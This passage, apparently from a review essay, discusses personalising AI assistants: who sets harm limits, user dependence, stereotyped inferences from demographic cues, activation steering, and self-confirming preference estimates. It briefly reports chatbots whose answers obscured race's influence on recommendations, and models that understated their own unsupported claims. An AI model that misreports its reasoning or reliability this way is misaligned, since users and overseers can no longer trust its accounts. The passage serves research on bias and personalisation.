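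This depends on the crowd agreeing about safety. When the researchers randomly flipped some of the choices, task performance held up but safety got worse. If some of the crowd prefer jokes mocking an ethnic group, the method may learn that mockery as one of the behaviours available to everybody. If the whole crowd shares a prejudice, the method would learn it as a safety rule.

In an extension, Lin and Brown let users share a measure of harm but tolerate different amounts of it. The only limit that everyone then agrees on is the most permissive user's:

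total harm ≤ the highest limit that any user accepts

If 999 people accept a total of 1 and one person accepts 10, the shared limit is 10. Lin and Brown also point out that a system can exceed a total limit by switching between behaviours that each stay within it. Dependence may build up in a similar way, and a limit on single replies would not prevent it, because a year of replies can be harmful even when each one is harmless.

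### Who sets the limits

Kirk and colleagues propose three tiers, in which a lower tier can never override a higher one:

| Tier | Who decides | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fixed restrictions | National or international law, implemented by the company that provides the model | No terrorist content or threats of violence |
| 2. Optional restrictions and requirements | The company that provides the model or the application | A house style; several viewpoints on contested questions |
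| 3. Personal preferences | The user | Tone, length and anything else the first two tiers allow |

Under this scheme, a user could have a rude or sarcastic assistant but not a racist one. Kirk and colleagues suggest that an assistant should mostly refuse requests that break the first tier, but could answer those that break the second with a warning, an explanation or an offer of support.

Gârbacea sorts behaviours by their effects. Style, format and level of expertise mainly affect the user, and the model can adapt them freely. Value-laden or emotionally charged topics, and conversations with vulnerable people, need safeguards such as transparency and user control. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and the handling of content that harms third parties should stay the same whatever the user prefers.

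Critics can object that shared limits bring back the aggregation that personalisation was meant to replace. Someone has to decide what counts as harm, and it may well be the same narrow group whose preferences shaped pooled models. If most people in a country disapprove of contraception, pooled judgements might class frank answers about it as harmful. The people who need those answers would then lose them, much as low-income students lost information about the Pell Grant. A harm score trained on comparisons would also depend, as Borda count does, on which answers the developers sampled.

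Without shared limits, however, any user could redefine harm. If c depended on each user's choices, the user who likes sneering jokes would teach the assistant that such jokes are harmless. The constraint would then allow whatever she already wanted, and the people she insults would have no way to object.

Gârbacea calls the choice between personalisation and shared standards a false dichotomy. She argues that open deliberation and decisions people can contest can make limits on personalisation legitimate, as they do for laws in societies whose members disagree about values. This is a good answer to the charge that limits are arbitrary. Limits do bring back collective choice, but they determine much less than a pooled reward, which shapes the length, tone and content of every answer. A limit rules out certain answers and leaves the rest to the user. People can also challenge a published rule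 more easily than an average of anonymous comparisons.

The case for shared limits is therefore strong where third parties bear the harm, but neither proposal defines exactly where those limits should be. Kirk and colleagues leave open which principles companies should use to decide what belongs in the second tier, and their first tier varies with local law, which may be unjust. They also note that anyone with enough skill and computing power can run a model with downloadable weights and ignore the tiers.

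Companies are especially poorly placed to set limits on users' dependence on their assistants. Kirk and colleagues propose a scheme that relies on companies acting in good faith or under regulation, and they also warn that personalised models could compete for attention as social media feeds do. A company that earns more when people talk to its assistant for longer has a reason to allow more dependence.

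### Protecting people from their own preferences

Gârbacea's distinction between internal and external effects gives little guidance when a preference harms only the user. That test would let an assistant adapt to a climber who wants to go without a rope. Yet she also lists content that could harm users among the things that must stay universal. These two statements conflict unless some harms to oneself are serious enough to override the user's choice, and she doesn't say which harms those are.

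A strict rule would be paternalistic. It would treat the climber like someone who has misunderstood her medication, and it could drive both to sources that give no warnings. But an assistant can respect autonomy without maximising a reward estimated from a few late-night choices. As Gârbacea argues, autonomy includes the capacity to form, examine and revise one's preferences as well as to have them satisfied. An assistant that explains the danger and then respects an informed decision supports that capacity better than one that refuses or simply complies.

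Users themselves are the most promising source of limits on preferences they would disown. Gârbacea notes that people have preferences about their preferences, such as not wanting to be trapped in a filter bubble. The lonely user could tell the assistant in the afternoon to end conversations at midnight, and the assistant would follow that instruction even if she wanted to keep talking at one in the morning. She should still be able to cancel it, perhaps with a day's delay, because the rules people set for themselves can also be mistaken. If the assistant only inferred that she would disown a preference, it would again be overruling her on a guess.

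Accurate personalisation can also keep people as they are. Once the assistant in the running example is 96% sure that a user is "detailed", it may stop showing her short answers. She then can't choose one, so the assistant gets no evidence if her taste changes. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a known problem in recommender systems, where people rate only what the system has shown them and so come to behave more and more like their past selves. The harm is small for answer length, but more serious if a user rarely sees arguments that might have changed her mind about politics or religion.

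Gârbacea suggests maximising preference satisfaction subject to a second constraint, that users should see a diversity of views. The simplest version would occasionally show the user the kind of answer they favour less and record whether they now prefer it. That would help the assistant track changes in the user's preferences, but somebody would again have to decide which views to include.

Pooled training doesn't avoid the problem. Gârbacea cites a study in which extensive use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. Shared limits can also entrench views. Kirk and colleagues want the first tier to stay stable over time, so that regulators have something fixed to check in a system that keeps adapting. That stability would also preserve lawmakers' current judgements about what is harmful, including some that later generations may reject.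 Users and the people affected therefore need a way to challenge the limits that doesn't depend on their choices in a chat.

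## When the model is wrong about the user

An assistant that knows exactly what a user prefers can still flatter her or help her do harm. It can also be mistaken about her, in four ways that call for different remedies:

- It infers a wrong attribute from a cue, such as taking a man who asks about clothing design for a woman.
- It infers a wrong preference from a correct attribute, such as assuming that a nurse must enjoy yoga.
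- It treats somebody else's evidence as hers, perhaps because her brother used her account.
- It keeps an estimate after she or her task has changed, and still writes for the student she was last year.

### Attributes inferred from cues

Implicit personalisation is when a model adapts its answers to hints about who the user is. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, built 14,000 conversations from templates to test what models infer from such hints. Each simulated user introduced themselves, sometimes stating their age, gender, race or economic status, and then sent six messages asking for advice about things such as foods and hobbies. In some conversations, these items were stereotypically associated with a particular group. All three models tested inferred the user's group from the stereotypes, especially gender and race. For some groups, this happened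 even when the user had begun by stating a different identity.

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, studied how cues to a user's identity affect film recommendations. They had GPT-4o write 50 sets of matched conversations, each with five exchanges. In one version, every user message contained a cue, such as a food, a hobby or a cultural reference, but none stated the user's identity. In a neutral version, filler replaced the cues. Every conversation ended with the same request for five films. The researchers tested cues for nine groups (three racial, two gender and four age) on five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They measured how much the films' plots differed from those in the neutral version, and how many more films GPT-4o associated with the cued group.

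Recommendations shifted significantly in 31 of the 45 combinations of model and group. Each combination had two chances to reach significance at the 5% level, so about four would have done so by chance if cues had no effect. Cues that the user was Black or a child changed the recommendations of all five models, while cues that the user was White changed none.

A shift towards a stereotype isn't always a mistake. Someone who mentions a Kwanzaa celebration may want a film about a Black family, and a child should get films suitable for children. The study had no real users to judge the recommendations. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that it also can't distinguish between inferring a user's group and continuing the topic of the conversation.

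### Suppressing the internal signal

To find what drives the shift, the researchers subtracted a model's internal activity in the neutral conversation from its activity in the matching one with cues. Where cues had strong effects, a larger difference went with a larger change in recommendations, with a correlation of up to 0.87. They then averaged these differences to find a direction v associated with each attribute, and suppressed it in three of the models while they wrote:

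h′ = h − α (v · h) v

Here h is the activity at one layer and v has length 1. Setting α to 1 removes exactly the part of h that lies along v, and higher values reverse the direction of that part.

The researchers tested this on conversations that combined two kinds of cue, such as race and age. With α at 5, suppressing the race direction in Qwen3 8B lowered the share of films associated with a racial group by 9 to 13 points. Suppressing a random direction had almost no effect. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by at most 2.8 points. In Qwen3 8B, suppression changed the recommendations 2.5 to 9.2 times as much as instructing the model to ignore demographics did. In Mistral 7B, the instruction sometimes moved the recommendations towards the stereotype.

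However, suppression was not very precise. Across the three models, it significantly reduced the targeted kind of film in only 7 of 18 tests, and it left the other kind unchanged in only 3 of those 7. In Qwen3 8B, suppressing race also reduced the films associated with an age group by about 10 points, which could remove a useful adaptation for children.

### The same identity, signalled differently

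Real conversations usually contain weaker hints about a user's demographics than constructed ones. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) added questions about pay, benefits, health, law and politics to the end of real conversations from PRISM and Community Alignment. They also had Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, infer PRISM users' demographics, but it did better than always guessing the most common group for only two of seven attributes, gender and English proficiency.

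Where recommended salaries differed significantly between groups, the gap was at most $571, while individual conversations could change the recommendation by up to $20,000. The conversation's topic was the best predictor of the recommended salary. For example, Llama 3.1 8B recommended higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel and lower ones after conversations about budgets or job searches. Younger people talk more about job searches, which helps explain why they received slightly lower recommendations. A model can therefore disadvantage a group without inferring who belongs to it. An instruction to ignore user characteristics helped only with the political questions.

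Two studies from January 2026 show that findings also depend on how researchers signal a user's identity. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, used names, explicit statements or chat histories to indicate a user's age, gender or race to seven models. They looked for significant differences between groups in 24 combinations of task and attribute. Names in the system prompt produced a difference in one combination, real chat histories in nine, and explicit statements by the user in 20. Another signal produced exactly the same differences as chat histories in only two of those nine combinations.

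*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 14.8 million prompts run on three models, including GPT-5.2. The questions were about health care, pay and law, and the right answers didn't depend on race or gender. The researchers measured how each signal of a user's race or gender changed the answers compared with no signal. The changes correlated at 0.98 between Black and White users with the same kind of signal, but at only 0.66 between different kinds of signal for the same race. How the model learned a user's race therefore affected its answers more than which race it was.

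In eight of nine combinations of task and model, at least two signals showed racial gaps in opposite directions. A study using only one signal would have disagreed with the majority of signals about the gap's direction 32% of the time.

Asking a model what it has inferred about a user doesn't reveal everything that affects its answers. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-5.2 identified the user's race over 99% of the time when prompts described the user as Black, but less than 2% of the time from chat histories. OLMo 2 7B never inferred that a user was Black from African American English, yet the dialect changed its answers more than it changed the other two models' answers.

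These results show that a claim of bias should specify which signal of the user's group was tested, not that models treat groups equally. A test using only names could miss worse treatment of people who write in a dialect, while a test using explicit statements could exaggerate the bias in ordinary chats. Both studies recommend testing several signals, especially ones that occur in real use.

### Wrong preferences from correct facts

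A model can infer the wrong preferences from correct information about a user. Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) found in *Stereotype or Personalization?* that chatbots gave racially stereotypical recommendations both to users who stated their race and to users who only hinted at it. For users who had stated their race, any error was in the preferences the chatbots assumed. When users asked whether race had influenced the recommendations, the chatbots' answers obscured its influence.

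Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tested whether ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, would generalise from a few political opinions. Through its memory or its custom instructions, they gave it four statements typical of either Republican or Democratic voters, on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination. They then asked it eight questions about other subjects. When asked how to improve America, ChatGPT recommended securing the border if its custom instructions were Republican and investing in clean energy if they were Democratic. Generalising in this way can be wrong for a user who, for example, opposes abortion but wants clean energy.

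The study is suggestive at best. For most questions, the researchers collected only one answer per version, so they can't rule out random variation. Answers from the two Republican versions, one using memory and the other custom instructions, had a slightly smaller share of words in common (0.23) than answers from a Republican and a Democratic version that both used memory (0.24). Answers about recent scientific developments and the effects of climate change hardly differed between versions.

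In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) measured how much models invent about a user. They gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 fictional people, then set tasks such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the person's apartment. An independent judge, Claude Opus 4.7, found that between 35% and 49% of each model's claims about the person lacked adequate support. The average was 27% for the most concrete task and 59% for the most imaginative. Some of this guessing is reasonable, since nobody could describe a stranger's apartment without it, but a guess can cause trouble if the system stores it as a fact.

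### Evidence from another person or an earlier time

An assistant can receive information about other people through shared use, connected data such as a user's files, and sensors that pick up people nearby, according to the review *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026). If the assistant attributes that information to the user, it can build a confident profile of somebody who doesn't exist. The model in the running example assigned a 99% probability to a user being "short" after five choices of each kind. It would assign the same probability if a "detailed" user and a "short" user shared an account and made five choices each.

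Models can also mistake who is being addressed. In one test in *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (2026), a study of shared virtual spaces, Qwen3.6 identified the person addressed 99.5% of the time when the speaker was facing them. When the speaker faced someone else, accuracy was 9%, and a warning that orientation could mislead raised it only to 15%. *MemFail* (2026) tests for a related mistake by storing an essay about one named person and then asking questions on behalf of someone else the system has no information about. Another person's conversation can also affect a model without any mix-up of facts, as it did in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests of sycophancy.

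Estimates also go out of date. After ten detailed choices, the model in the running example would need eight short ones before the probability that the user is "detailed" fell below 0.20. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) describes a user whose food preferences changed over a series of tasks. One memory system retrieved the records most similar to each request and had no way to give outdated ones less weight. It did worse than a system that kept rewriting a summary. *AlpsBench* (2026), which uses real dialogues, also found that models had difficulty with changing preferences. *HorizonBench* (2026) covers a harder case, in which an event implies a new preference before the user mentions it.

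Some apparent changes in a user's preferences are only changes of context. A person may want detailed answers at work and short ones while cooking. *CAPTURE* (2026) therefore separates abrupt, gradual and recurring changes from cases where two preferences are valid in different areas of life. If a model treats a difference in context as a change of taste, its estimate will swing back and forth and often be wrong for the current task.

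### How a wrong estimate confirms itself

Suppose the model in the running example has learned that a certain cue, such as a question about physics, is ten times likelier from a "detailed" user, when in fact both types show it equally often. If a new user shows the cue first, the model multiplies the initial odds of 0.25 by ten:

P("detailed" user, given the cue) = 2.5 / 3.5 ≈ 0.71

Each short choice then divides the odds by eight, as in the original Bayesian update:

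| What the model has seen | Probability that she is "detailed" |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 |
| The cue | 0.71 |
| The cue and one short choice | 0.24 |
| The cue and two short choices | 0.04 |

Two contrary choices bring the probability below 0.20. A "short" user picks the short answer 80% of the time, so there is a 90% chance that her choices bring it below 0.20 within three comparisons.

But an assistant that gives each user the kind of answer she probably wants will write only detailed ones for this user. She never gets to choose a short one instead, so the estimated probability that she prefers detailed answers stays at 0.71. The cue is uninformative, so 80% of the users who show it prefer short answers, and all of them will keep getting detailed ones. If the assistant also counts every answer she doesn't complain about as a choice of the detailed answer, the probability rises above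 0.99 after three answers, even though accepting the only answer available is almost no evidence of a preference.

Several studies suggest that such loops could occur. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that user profiles and memories worsened "preference narrowing", in which answers reinforce an echo chamber, by an average of 42% across 13 models. In a pilot by Sun and colleagues, nine of 12 models steadily added inferred attributes to their memory over eight rounds, and the five that added them fastest removed at most 5% of earlier ones. But the pilot used only two fictional people, and its prompt included an instruction to preserve what the models had stored.

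According to *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), personalisation replaces the shared echo chamber that a pooled model can create with a smaller one for each user. Gârbacea, who argues for personalised training, concedes that satisfying current preferences too well may remove the friction that leads people to reconsider them.

### Which inferences users accept

In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that inferred personal information from people's ChatGPT histories and linked each inference to the messages behind it. Eighteen regular users rated 215 inferences. They considered 77% of them accurate and gave an average comfort rating of 4.0 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one. The 23 inferences they found both surprising and intrusive had an average comfort rating of 1.7.

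Participants were uncomfortable with 22 inferences because they were wrong, and with another 15 even though they were right. Some mistakes occurred because the tool drew on a pasted job description or another person's use of a shared account, or treated a single request as a habit. One participant wanted to be able to reply, "chat, you're wrong. Like, I only asked you one time."

Participants wanted to correct false inferences, restrict the use of true ones and let temporary ones expire. Their average comfort rating was 3.75 when the AI company used an inference to improve future conversations, 2.6 when advertisers used it and 2.3 when outside tools used it to act on the user's behalf. The participants were mostly young and familiar with AI, and the tool's inferences may differ from ChatGPT's. But *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), an earlier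 interview study, also found that users wanted to edit and delete memories and to know why the assistant had used them.

### Remedies

The most general remedy is for the model to remain more uncertain. Suppose the model in the running example assigns a 90% chance to the cue meaning nothing, and "short" users show the cue equally often whether or not it means something. The cue multiplies the odds by only 1.9, and the probability rises to 0.32 instead of 0.71. The model could also assume that, before each choice, there is a 5% chance that the user's type has been redrawn at random from the population. Three short choices, instead of eight, would then overturn ten detailed ones. The drawback is that a single uncharacteristic choice would lower the probability from 0.99 to 0.70.

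Models' own reports of uncertainty are an unreliable basis for choosing which model to use. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the models that reported the fewest unsupported claims tended to make the most, though this pattern is uncertain with only 12 models. Qwen3 8B flagged 13% of its claims as unsupported, while the judge flagged 49% of them. Self-checks were more useful for deciding which of a model's claims to doubt.

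Uncertainty about a user helps only if the assistant collects evidence that could change its inferences, for example by occasionally offering a short answer alongside a long one. It should ask the user before making a consequential change, such as adjusting financial advice to fit an inferred family situation. But it shouldn't ask for a user's race before recommending a salary, because race should have no effect on the answer.

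Showing users their profile lets them correct the errors they recognise, which is easier with a readable summary like those in PLUS than with a user vector. With Monteiro and colleagues' links to the original messages, users could also see when an inference came from a pasted document or from somebody else. But correcting the text may not correct the model's behaviour. In Neplenbroek and colleagues' 2025 experiments, stereotypes sometimes outweighed an identity the user had stated. The researchers corrected this by steering the model's internal activity towards the stated identity, which a user can't do from a settings page. Developers should therefore check that answers change after a correction.

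Separate profiles for work and home, or for each person on a shared account, would prevent some mix-ups and let a user keep different preferences in different contexts. But each profile would have less evidence. If a user makes six choices, split evenly between work and home, each profile gets only three. A compromise is to share stable preferences, such as language, across profiles and separate those that vary with the task.

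When the evidence is weak or irrelevant, the assistant can fall back on a general default, as P-DPO does for unknown users. But Hu and colleagues found that current memory systems often retrieve memories even when none is relevant, and that models then attend too heavily to them. Using a default avoids acting on a bad guess about one person, but it isn't neutral. Without any cue, two of the three models in Tonneau and colleagues' study inferred that nearly every user was White. Falling back therefore makes most sense when the default has worked well for similar requests, and the user still needs an easy way to ask for something different.
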